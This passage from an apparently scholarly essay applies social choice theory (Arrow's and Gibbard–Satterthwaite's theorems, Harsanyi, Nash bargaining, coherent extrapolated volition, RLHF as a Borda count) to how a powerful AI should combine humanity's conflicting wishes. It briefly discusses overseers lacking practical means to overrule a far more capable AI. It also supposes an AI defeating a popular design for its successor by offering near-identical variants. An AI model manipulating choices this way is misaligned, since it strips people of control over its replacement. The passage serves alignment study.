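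One reply is that engineers could build an AI that was unable to want to harm people. Sparrow doubts that this is possible and that such a machine would count as an agent. He adds that permanently fixing its aims would be dangerous if they were slightly wrong. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers the point about agency well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet are still agents. Luck also applies Sparrow's argument to God, who could overrule anyone and whom nobody could remove. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, so those who would welcome God have to reject one of its premises.

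Some people will accept that conclusion. The comparison also favours the AI too much. In the conception of God that Luck uses, perfect goodness follows from God's other attributes, while the AI's goodness would depend on its engineers. Engineers make mistakes, so even someone who doesn't think a kind master makes people unfree has a strong practical reason to want a check on the host.

A written right to overrule the host wouldn't be enough. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares such an AI with an independent central bank. People can accept the bank's independence partly because legislators can change its mandate and occasionally do. If the AI is far more capable than its overseers, they may have the same formal right but no practical way to use it.

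Separate worlds would make the dependence worse. In a shared city, people can share what they know, strike and protest. Pettit thinks that contesting power requires public discussion, but the residents of separate worlds could reach one another only through the host, which would control everything they saw. If the residents were software, the host would also run their minds.

The designers could aim for freedom from domination rather than from interference, and give people real control over the host. This would answer Sparrow, but it wouldn't remove the conflict between liberty and unanimity that Sen found. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, shows that republican freedom leads to a version of the same conflict. He argues that republicans can't easily escape it by assuming that people's preferences won't produce it. They could hardly accept that assumption anyway,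 since they object to any freedom that depends on other people happening to want the right things.

The simplest form of control would be a switch that turned the host off, but using it would end eight billion private worlds and kill every resident who had become software. Those who had kept their bodies would wake up in a physical world that only the host had been maintaining.

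## How are choices that cannot be divided to be made?

Eight billion people can't each decide whether the host has an off switch, because either it has one or it doesn't. People in separate worlds would still share the AI and therefore its design. Those who kept their bodies on Earth would also share a climate. A Siberian farmer who wishes for two more degrees of warmth and an islander who wishes for lower seas can't both get what they want. Clara and Tom need one law about what counts as interference, since they can't each apply their own definition to the same extension. When Otto creates 90 people, everyone else has to share the universe with them.

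The non-interference rule doesn't settle these choices, because every option, including doing nothing, frustrates somebody, so the AI needs a procedure for turning conflicting wishes into one decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that friends who disagree about dinner can eat at different restaurants. But if the United States government adopted two AI systems for its citizens, it would in effect split the country.

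An example from Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, shows what people lose when they must share one choice. There are two equally common types of user and two possible answers. Each type gets 1 unit from its preferred answer and nothing from the other. If an AI gives each type its preferred answer, users get 1 unit on average. If everyone must get the same answer, or the same lottery between the two, the average is 1/2.

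### Votes that go in a circle

The obvious procedure is a majority vote. Suppose Amara, Boris and Chen have to decide who may overrule the AI: an elected council, a panel of judges, or a jury chosen by lot.

| | Amara | Boris | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best** | Council | Judges | Jury |
| **Second** | Judges | Jury | Council |
| **Worst** | Jury | Council | Judges |

Amara and Chen prefer the council to the judges. Amara and Boris prefer the judges to the jury. Boris and Chen prefer the jury to the council. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, even though each person's ranking is consistent. If the AI holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so an AI that chose the order of the votes would be choosing the result. For example, if the council and the judges go first, the council wins and then loses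 to the jury.

Other voting methods can choose a winner when majority preferences form a circle, but they can choose different winners. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

| Method | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
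| Instant runoff | Drops the option with the fewest first places, then recounts | A, by 12 to 11 over B |
| Ranked pairs | Ignores the narrowest majority in the circle, which is A's over B | B |

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could avoid such problems. He wanted one that would turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for society, and he set five conditions. Two of them are also in Sen's theorem: the method must accept any rankings and obey the Pareto principle. The other three are:

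- **Consistency.** Society's ranking covers every pair of options and never goes in a circle.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **No dictator.** There is nobody whose preferences society always adopts, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no method for a finite number of people meets all five. The independence condition is the least familiar, and the Borda count violates it. Among the 23 voters, C beats B by 25 points to 24. Suppose the four who rank the options CAB move A to last place. They still prefer C to B, so nobody has changed how they rank those two. But B gains four points and now beats C by 28 to 25.

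The proof works by showing that power shrinks into the hands of one person. Call a group *decisive* if society ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the group does. By the Pareto principle, the whole population is decisive. Now suppose that Amara and Boris together are decisive, and that people's rankings are those in the first table. Both prefer the judges to the jury, so society must too. There are two places society could put the council:

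1. If it ranks the council above the jury, Amara has got her way against both of the others.
2. If it doesn't, the council is no higher than the jury, which is below the judges. Society therefore ranks the judges above the council, and Boris has got his way against both of the others.

By independence, whoever wins will win again whenever people divide the same way over those two options. This power also extends to other pairs. Suppose Amara won, and she now ranks the council first, the jury second and the judges third, while everyone else ranks the jury first and the other two in any order. Society ranks the council above the jury because Amara does, and the jury above the judges because everyone does. To be consistent, it must rank the council above the judges, however the others rank those two. Similar steps show that Amara is decisive over every pair, which makes her a dictator.

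The argument also works if each name stands for millions of people. A decisive group of any size can be cut in half, and one half will be decisive. Starting with eight billion people, it takes at most 33 cuts to reach a single person.

Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for training an AI democratically, and recommends that developers publish the rule they use. This seems sensible because the choice of rule can decide the winner. But the theorem doesn't rule out democratic training. The Borda count treats all voters alike, so it has no dictator, but it violates independence. Conitzer and colleagues describe weakening independence as the general way to avoid dictators and people with vetoes.

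That fault would matter more if the AI drew up the list of options. In another of Conitzer and colleagues' examples, 52 per cent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly, with 26 per cent choosing each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 per cent of first choices. An AI could similarly defeat a popular design for its successor by offering two nearly identical versions of it.

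### Who gains by lying?

Arrow assumed that the method had people's true rankings. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately showed that people can have a reason to hide them. Their theorem covers any method that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, if at least three options can win. Unless the method has a dictator, somebody will in some situations be able to get a result he prefers by misreporting his ranking.

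The nine voters who rank the options BCA are in that position under the Borda count, because C is winning by a point. If one of them falsely puts C last, B and C tie. If two do it, B wins. But if all nine do it, A, the option they like least, wins with 29 points. Each of them therefore has to guess how many of the others will lie.

People can also exaggerate how much they want something. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, three people rate a chatbot's answer out of 10, and the AI takes the average. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two give it a 6, so the average is 5. If the first person says 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to his real rating of 3. If the AI used the median (the middle rating) instead, lying wouldn't help him, because the median is 6 either way.

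*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. It shows that with one existing method, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about some feature of the answers that no rater, including him, cares about. It also uses a version of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem to prove that a method that never rewards lying can, with *k* raters, do *k* times worse than the best possible result.

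An AI could make a choice that cannot be divided by drawing one person's ballot at random. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its owner gets whatever they voted for. But suppose each of 100 people has a favorite design for the AI that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and that a compromise is worth 0.99 to everybody. The random ballot always selects one person's favorite, which is worth an average of 0.01 per person, while the compromise would be worth 99 times as much.

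Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by making a stronger assumption, that the AI can adjust each relevant feature of its behaviour independently. A rule based on medians then makes lying nearly useless, and its result approaches the best possible one as the number of raters and the amount of data per rater grow. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, an AI can hold a separate vote on each question it will face without giving anyone a reason to lie. Exaggeration doesn't help because only the direction of each vote counts. For the same reason, people who care a lot about a question can lose to a slightly larger number who hardly care.

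### A lawyer for each person

Kosoy's bargain among everyone alive also depends on knowing what people want, and Kosoy saw that they would have reasons to misstate it. One suggestion was to give each person an "AI lawyer" that would make the best possible case for them. People would have no reason to lie to their own lawyer, and skilled negotiators would have no advantage.

A reader objected that the lawyers would then lie to each other. In Kosoy's bargain, everyone dies if the parties fail to agree, so a lawyer can rule out a mediocre outcome by claiming that its client would rather die. Suppose two clients have 10 units to share and would each prefer any share to death. If both lawyers insist on at least 6, no division satisfies both, and both clients die. This danger would make a careful lawyer bluff less often, but the reader argued that some chance of disaster would always remain. If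 the real penalty for failing to agree were milder than death, the lawyers would bluff more.

Kosoy agreed that the lawyers weren't a very satisfactory solution and listed some alternatives. The AI might use perfect lie detectors, if they could catch people who had deceived themselves. It might start with assumptions about human values that ruled out the most blatant lies. Or it might learn from what people did before they had any reason to mislead it. The last idea seems the most promising, but Kosoy wondered whether old records would contain enough information. They probably contain little about how many new people Otto should be allowed to create.

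### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems concern methods that use only rankings, and both allow people to have any rankings. Arrow's result no longer holds if the AI can compare how strongly people feel. Suppose that, on a common scale, the council, the judges and the jury are worth 10, 9 and 0 to Amara, 0, 10 and 2 to Boris, and 8, 7 and 10 to Chen. The totals are 18, 26 and 12, so the judges win and there is no circle. Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports adding utilities in this way. The AI would still have to get honest numbers from people, who can exaggerate numbers more easily than rankings.

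It would also need the common scale, and a scale that looks fair can give one person control. One proposal adjusts each person's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread across the options. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* applies this to the choice of a successor AI. Most people would find many designs nearly ideal and many others terrible. One person, Bob, wants exactly one design and considers all the others equally worthless.

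With *N* possible designs, Bob's utilities are 1 for his favourite and 0 for the rest, so their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 1/√*N*. Someone who gives 1 to half the designs and 0 to the other half has a standard deviation of 1/2. Once the AI has rescaled their utilities to make the standard deviations equal, the gap between Bob's best and worst designs counts √*N*/2 times as much as the other person's. With 10²¹ designs, Bob's preference would outweigh the opposing preferences of almost 16 billion such people.

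The theorems also have less force if people's wishes share a common structure, as they may with the climate. Suppose everyone has an ideal temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. The median ideal then beats any warmer temperature, because everyone whose ideal is at or below the median votes for it, and it beats any colder one by the same reasoning. Majority preferences don't form a cycle, and nobody can move the median towards his own ideal by lying.

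This works only when people disagree about one thing. If they also care about rainfall and who pays, there may be no option that everyone accepts as the middle. Amara, Boris and Chen's options don't fit on a line either. If they did, the middle option would be nobody's last choice, but each of the three options is somebody's last choice.

### A majority that hardly cares

A majority can also agree on something terrible. Cederborg imagines that 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. If an option beats every other in a head-to-head vote, a rule that meets the *Condorcet criterion* must choose it. An AI that followed such a rule would therefore hurt the 49 per cent, however weak the majority's preference was.

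Cederborg points out that the criterion was developed for elections, where a narrow majority that tried this would risk a civil war. Most people who only mildly wanted to hurt their neighbours wouldn't take that risk, but an all-powerful AI carrying out the vote would remove it.

Settling votes by chance would bring back some of the risk. If the AI drew one ballot at random, the minority would win 49 per cent of the time, so the majority would prefer to negotiate. According to Cederborg, people's representatives bargain on roughly this basis in the latest published version of coherent extrapolated volition. But this bargaining gives an advantage to anyone who wants to do harm.

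When the AI draws a ballot at random, a person with a crueller wish can demand more from everyone else. Suppose 99 people agree on an outcome worth 10 to each of them, and Bill thinks they all deserve to suffer. If the AI drew his ballot, each of the others would get −1,000. Without a deal, each can expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so they would do better to give up all 10 units in return for Bill's agreement. If Bill wanted only a milder punishment, worth −10 to each of them, they could expect 9.8 without a deal and would give up at most 0.2.

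A limit on harm would protect the minority without rewarding Bill. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while capping how much any person or group may lose. Most people would want such a cap, and it resembles what the non-interference rule was meant to provide. But someone has to decide what counts as a loss and how much loss to allow. If people decide that by majority vote, the 51 per cent can choose a cap that leaves the others unprotected.

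### Training a chatbot as an election

AI companies already combine people's conflicting wishes when they train chatbots on human comparisons of answers. They usually fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The standard method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person chooses answer *a* over answer *b* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))), where *r* is the score.

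Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this amounts to a Borda count. If the reward model has unlimited data and can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. It therefore tends to rank an answer that most people find acceptable above one that some love and others hate. Near-copies of an answer can change the result, as with the two floors of the restaurant, and chatbots produce them constantly.

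Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn that differences between elections and this kind of training stop well-known theorems from applying directly. One difference is that a reward model must score answers nobody has rated, so it can't set each score separately. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They prove that the standard training method can then violate even the Pareto principle, giving *b* a higher score than *a* although every rater prefers *a*. This can happen because the same weights must fit every comparison, so fitting the many disputed ones can reverse one on which everyone agrees. The method can also fail to follow majority preferences even when they form a consistent ranking that the model could represent. They designed another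 rule that avoids both failures.

More flexible models don't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the Pareto principle can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width. Their "voters" are principles such as helpfulness, so an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic could get the higher score. They prove that weighted sums satisfy the Pareto principle, but only under idealised conditions in which the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines how much the answers' scores would need to be adjusted separately for a weighted-sum model to respect unanimous and majority preferences. The proofs of failure use constructed examples to show that these failures are possible,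 but they don't show how often they occur in real chatbots.

Even a perfect reward model would lack information about how much people care. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the resulting loss as *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, and that the method has unlimited comparisons. The parameter β measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better.

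In an example of the kind they use, with β = 5, about 9 per cent of people get 1 from answer A and nothing from any other. The remaining 91 per cent get nothing from A and 0.04 from each of the others. The minority choose A over a rival 99 per cent of the time, and the majority choose it 45 per cent of the time because they hardly care. Overall, every answer wins half its comparisons, so the data look like coin tosses, even though A is worth about two and a half times as much on average as any other answer.

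Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is about 2.53 when β is 5. The table compares two methods for large β. In practice, developers also keep the trained chatbot's answers close to the original model's, and the last column includes that restriction.

| Method | Distortion with no restriction | Distortion if the chatbot must stay close to the original |
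|---|---|---|
| Standard training | At least about β, and at most on the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

*Nash learning* does as well as any method can. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average, without using the scores. For Amara, Boris and Chen, it would give the council, the judges and the jury a one-third chance each. This is a fair way to handle circular preferences, but people may not want to choose at random who can overrule an AI.

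Brodkey and colleagues improve on this by letting the AI give different groups different answers. Their method meets Gölz and colleagues' bound in every group at once, even when the groups overlap, and it can do much better if a group's members like the same thing. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The improvement comes from dividing the choice, so it isn't available for the climate or the off switch.

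## How do other ways of combining wishes compare?

Suppose nine people in a hamlet dislike a tenth, Ivo. They share an AI that can make his life worse by any amount *h* from 0 to 1, and each of the nine enjoys this exactly as much as Ivo minds it. Each of the nine has 1 + *h* units of utility, and Ivo has 1 − *h*. If the ten can't agree on what the AI should do, it does nothing, and they all have 0.

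The non-interference rule sets *h* at 0, because any higher level interferes with Ivo. Leximin also gives 0, because it prioritizes the worst-off person, who is Ivo whenever *h* is above 0. But the non-interference rule's result depends on the baseline. Without the AI, Ivo would have 0, so even *h* = 1 leaves him no worse off. The rule protects him only if the baseline is the life he would have if the AI served everyone and harmed nobody.

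Other ways of combining wishes can also settle matters such as the climate, which the non-interference rule cannot. But doing so may leave people like Ivo much worse off.

### Adding up utility

Together the nine gain 9*h* and Ivo loses *h*, so the total is 10 + 8*h*. An AI that maximises the total sets *h* at 1, which leaves each of the nine with 2 and Ivo with nothing.

The main argument for adding utility is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It starts from gambles, which can show how much someone prefers one thing to another. Ana, who likes tea best, then coffee, then water, might be equally happy with a coffee or with a coin toss between tea and water. Coffee is then halfway between the other two for her, so the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit her preferences. If she is instead equally happy with a coffee or with a 1 in 99 chance of tea and otherwise water, the numbers 100, 2 and 1 fit.

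Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles by *expected utility*, the average utility of a gamble's possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and that society should too. He also extended the Pareto principle to gambles, so that society must be indifferent between two gambles if everyone in it is. From these assumptions he proved that society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

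*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with very little mathematics. Ana and Ben are enough to show how it works. Suppose the AI can use either of two coin tosses. One gives both people either their favourite drink or their least favourite. The other gives one person their favourite and the other their least favourite, and the coin decides who gets which. Each person has a half chance of their favourite either way, so neither cares which toss the AI uses, and society must be indifferent too. If pleasing neither counts as 0, then pleasing both must be worth as much as pleasing Ana alone plus pleasing Ben alone.

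Someone who cares about equality can object that society might reasonably prefer the first toss, even though neither Ana nor Ben does, because it always leaves them equally well off and the second never does.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. If Ivo's utility counted for more than nine times as much as each neighbour's, the AI would leave him alone. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk rule out unequal weights by adding anonymity, one of the conditions that led to leximin.

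Sen objected that utilities of this kind may not measure well-being. Suppose a woman's utility is the square root of her well-being. She would rather have 5 units of well-being for certain than toss a coin for 10 or nothing. If everyone is like her, Harsanyi's theorem gives a social ranking that is as averse to inequality as she is to risk. Two people with 5 units each have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with nothing have about 3.2, so the equal split ranks higher. The theorem can therefore support extra concern for people who are badly off. This hardly helps Ivo, though. If 1 + *h* and 1 − *h* measure well-being and the AI adds their square roots, it sets *h* at about 0.98.

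### Putting everyone on one scale

An AI that knows only how each person ranks gambles must put everyone's utilities on a common scale before adding them. The *zero–one rule* does this by setting each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. Another method gives everyone's utilities the same variance. Neither changes anything for Ivo, because all ten people's utilities already vary by the same amount between *h* = 0 and *h* = 1.

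*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends equal variance as the best way to give everyone an equal say. In its thought experiment, everyone starts out indifferent between all the options and has the same amount of credit to spend on moving options up or down. Most people spread their credit over many options. Bob outvotes billions of people because he spends all of his on the one successor AI he wants.

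The article is mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and who has far fewer options than an AI would. Its argument against the zero–one rule uses such a person, Sophie. She is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives a 1 per cent chance to a theory on which lying is always wrong and little else matters. The zero–one rule makes a single lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. The rule therefore forbids her to lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

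Among people, the zero–one rule would at least limit Bob to the same range as everyone else. But it would favour anyone who sees every option as either perfect or intolerable, so people would gain by pretending to see them that way. Abram Demski's *Comparing Utilities* explains that equal variance removes this incentive if everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is, but that in practice people don't agree. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no method of this kind is immune to lying if it respects the Pareto principle and has no dictator.

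### Bargaining

Bargaining avoids the need for a common scale. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash looked for a way to settle any bargain that would meet four conditions:

- **Scale.** Doubling the numbers for one person's utility makes no difference.
- **The Pareto principle.** No other outcome would be better for everyone.
- **Independence.** Removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen makes no difference.
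- **Symmetry.** It makes no difference who is listed first.

Only one solution meets all four. It picks the outcome with the highest product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point, which is 0 for everyone in the hamlet. Doubling Ivo's numbers doubles every product, so the same outcome is picked.

In the hamlet, the product is (1 + *h*)⁹(1 − *h*). Its logarithm is 9 ln(1 + *h*) + ln(1 − *h*), which is highest when 9/(1 + *h*) = 1/(1 − *h*). That gives 9 − 9*h* = 1 + *h*, so *h* = 0.8 and Ivo keeps 0.2. He keeps some because the product would be 0 if he had nothing.

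However, Ivo fares much worse as the number of hostile people grows. With *n* of them, the same steps give *h* = (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1). One enemy can't harm Ivo at all, but two get *h* = 1/3, and a million leave him with 1 − *h*, or about 0.000002. This is why Kosoy worried about notorious people when planning a bargain among everyone alive.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. As *Fair Utilitarianism* notes, they put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and equalised them instead of maximising their sum. Everyone therefore gets the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Each of the nine could get at most 2 and Ivo at most 1, so equal fractions require (1 + *h*)/2 = 1 − *h*, which gives *h* = 1/3. All ten get two thirds of their best result. The equation doesn't include the number of hostile people, so the harm to Ivo would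 be the same with one or a million.

This solution gives up Nash's independence condition. Suppose the AI could never harm Ivo by more than 0.5. The nine could then have at most 1.5 each, and (1 + *h*)/1.5 = 1 − *h* gives *h* = 0.2. So Ivo suffers more just because the AI could have done something worse to him, although nobody chose that option.

Ignoring numbers also helps people with enormous wishes. Suppose 100 people share 100 units of an AI's time. Ninety-nine of them are fully satisfied with 1 unit each, but Ulla benefits equally from every unit up to 100. If everyone gets the same fraction *f* of their best result, then 99*f* + 100*f* = 100, so *f* is about a half. Ulla gets about 50 units and each of the others gets about half a unit, whereas Nash's solution gives everyone 1 unit.

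The disagreement point affects Ivo more than the choice between the two formulas does. If the hamlet bargained from a point where the AI served everyone and harmed nobody, all ten would start with 1, and Ivo would refuse any *h* above 0. Kosoy's denosing operator produces that disagreement point in this case, because the other nine gain nothing by pressing for harm in its first bargain.

### What people would want if they knew more

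The nine might dislike Ivo only because of a false rumour. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), would correct their wishes before combining them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* starts with someone who asks a friend for orange juice. The friend finds none in the fridge and brings lemonade instead, having worked out that the person would have asked for it if she had known what was there. CEV would do this for everyone, working out what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts, had considered all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better.

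The AI would then act where these improved wishes agreed. For example, it would prevent extinction, since nearly everyone would presumably still want to avoid it, but it would leave pizza toppings alone, since people would probably still disagree about them.

CEV's main attraction is that its designers don't have to be right about ethics. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligent AI, they might have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle, and everyone after them would have been stuck with that goal. An AI told to do what the Greeks would want if they knew more could have corrected the mistake. CEV may also be easier to agree on than any list of values. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree to settle it by experiment.

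If the neighbours' dislike depended on the rumour, the AI would leave Ivo in peace under CEV. If they would still dislike him when they knew everything, the ten wouldn't agree, so the AI wouldn't act. It wouldn't harm him, but it might not stop the nine from harming him unless everyone's improved wishes included a general rule against such harm.

Leaving a matter alone also doesn't work for the climate or the off switch, where doing nothing is one of the disputed options. Arbital suggests that if two people want different juices and you can bring only one kind, you should look for one that both like. If there isn't one, you should pick a juice that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, tossing a coin to decide who gets the better deal. Arbital also says that a few people's strong wishes may outweigh many people's weak ones, so campaigners for animals wouldn't need to control the AI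 to protect animals. But the AI needs a common scale to compare the strength of wishes, so it again faces the problem that Bob exploited.

Cederborg raises a more basic difficulty in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. One person already has wishes, so she can complain that an AI has extrapolated them badly. Humanity has no single will until somebody picks a rule for settling disagreements, and different rules produce different wills. People therefore can't check whether a rule has described humanity's will correctly, and can only ask whether its results are good for them.

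Yudkowsky thought a team's first powerful AI should perform limited tasks, and that the team should agree in advance on CEV as the aim for a later one. Letting the programmers check CEV's result and reject it would be safer, because they could catch mistakes, but it could be less fair, because they may be tempted to impose their own wishes.

### A parliament for humanity

The latest published version of CEV settles disagreements through a parliament, where each person has a delegate who negotiates over what the AI will do. The delegates have to bargain as if the AI would draw one person's vote at random, which keeps a narrow majority from ignoring everyone else. The AI never actually makes the draw.

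In the hamlet, the draw would have a 9 in 10 chance of picking a vote for *h* = 1 and a 1 in 10 chance of picking Ivo's vote for *h* = 0. Each person's utility changes in proportion to *h*, so they would all value the draw the same as a certain *h* = 0.9. The nine would reject anything lower and Ivo would reject anything higher. The table shows the harm under each method with 9 hostile neighbours and with 99.

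| Method | Harm with 9 hostile people | Harm with 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up utility | 1 | 1 |
| Parliament with an imaginary draw | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Nash | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Leximin | 0 | 0 |
| Non-interference, if Ivo's baseline is *h* = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The parliament does much worse when the AI can inflict extreme harm. Bill, who thought everyone else deserved to suffer, could make 99 people give up all they had. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg shows that a fanatic who considers everyone else a heretic could get them to vote for their own punishment. Suppose 999 people would have 10 each if left alone, and the AI could devise a punishment worth −1,000,000 to each of them. A 1 in 1,000 chance of that is worse for them than a certain punishment worth −900, so their delegates would vote for the certain one. The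 fanatic's delegate would agree if the fanatic prefers a certain but lesser punishment to a small chance of the worst one.

If the worst punishment were ten times as bad, the lesser one they would accept would also be about ten times as bad. There may be no practical limit to how bad a punishment the AI could imagine. The fanatic isn't bluffing, because he wants the heretics punished.

In 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note on the Arbital page. He agreed that if 1 per cent of people sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and hell was 100 times as bad as heaven was good, that 1 per cent could take the entire future. He called this a "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, potentially including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

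The oversight arose partly because Bostrom had proposed the parliament for a different problem, that of one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Its delegates represent theories. They can disagree sharply, but hardly any delegate for a theory that a normal person takes seriously would want another delegate to suffer, whereas among billions of people, some will certainly want others to suffer.

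Removing the imaginary draw isn't enough, because a narrow majority could then do whatever it liked.

### Giving people a say over wishes about them

Cederborg proposes changing which wishes reach the parliament. The AI would count a wish about another person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or if that person would approve of counting it. The fanatic then has nothing to bargain with, because the heretics wouldn't approve of counting his wish to punish them. The nine's wish to harm Ivo isn't counted either, so *h* is 0. A mother's wish to give her son half her share still counts.

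Cederborg argues that an AI that gives each person a say over wishes about them no longer does what the group wants. Suppose Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to change him so he stops liking it. They agree about everything else and care equally about this. Any AI that carries out the group's will has to change Dave, but an AI that gives him a say over wishes about him leaves him alone. Cederborg therefore thinks people should give up the idea of serving a group's will, and that such a say is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

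The exception for concern about well-being is a weakness. Dave's neighbours might sincerely believe that cracking his knuckles is bad for him, and the father who wants his adult daughter to go to church may be concerned for her soul. Both wishes would count without the consent of the person concerned, which is the paternalism that Mill opposed. Cederborg later restated the remedy as a requirement that each person have "meaningful influence" over wishes that refer to them, but didn't specify how much.

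The remedy also covers different cases from the non-interference rule, because it depends on what a wish is about rather than on its effects. Clara's wish for two more storeys is about her own house, so the AI counts it and Tom has no special say over the loss of his view. Smoke, crowded beaches and the last plot by the lake raise the same problem. But the remedy doesn't let every frustrated person veto everything, so an AI could combine it with a voting or bargaining method to decide about the climate. It works better as a filter for one of those methods than as a complete rule.

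Some readers doubted that the problem was so severe. One imagined nine heretics, a fanatic who hates to see them get cake, and a machine that can make 20 cakes. If the fanatic gets 11 cakes and each heretic gets 1, his spite offsets 9 of his cakes and he is still 2 better off, so everyone gains without any filter. Cederborg replied that no amount of cake would compensate a zealot who thinks an AI is unethical unless it punishes heretics.

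The same reader suggested removing only wishes for other people to suffer. A wish for Dave to stop cracking his knuckles would still count, but a wish for him to be miserable would not. Cederborg answered that the fanatic's wish might be for the AI to be ethical, which this filter would miss. That seems right, but such a wish is also a problem for Cederborg's own remedy, because at least on its face it is about the AI. The designers would need a way to recognise that it is also about Steve.

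Other objections are about whether any of this will matter. A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* expects developers to build AI that follows instructions, partly because they would rather it serve their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg replied that people could later use an obedient AI to build one that serves everyone, and might have to choose the new AI's target in a hurry. For example, if the five permanent members of the UN Security Council controlled the obedient AI and a hostile political movement was about to take over one of them, the current governments might rush to act while they still agreed. A commenter on the earlier post appreciated the argument but doubted that a real superintelligence would have values as tidy as these proposals assume.

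### Agreeing on norms instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not combine everyone's preferences into a single aim. They point out that the preferences people report may not reflect their welfare or what they would accept as legitimate, and that maximising an aggregate is computationally intractable and gives people reasons to misreport what they want. They also object to having one powerful AI serve all of humanity. They would extend the idea of negotiating standards for an assistant to many AI systems, each with norms suited to its social role.

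This fits how people treat one another. People expect doctors to keep secrets and judges to be impartial, but don't require either to satisfy everyone's wishes as far as possible. People who disagree about religion can agree on what a good tutor does. In the hamlet, the ten might accept a norm that a shared assistant never helps some residents torment another, particularly if each could imagine being in Ivo's place.

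But an agreement needs a disagreement point too. If the hamlet gets no assistant until all ten agree on its norms, the nine can hold out for norms that let them harm Ivo a little, and he may have to give in because he would otherwise get 0. The proposal can avoid this by requiring fair conditions for the negotiation, but then those conditions protect him more than the agreement does.

Role-based norms also depend on having many systems with limited powers. If a single AI controls the climate or hosts everyone's private worlds, people must still agree on what it should do, and the norm for a good tutor won't help them. But for the assistants people use now, this approach seems more promising than any of the formulas.

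### Trading between moral views

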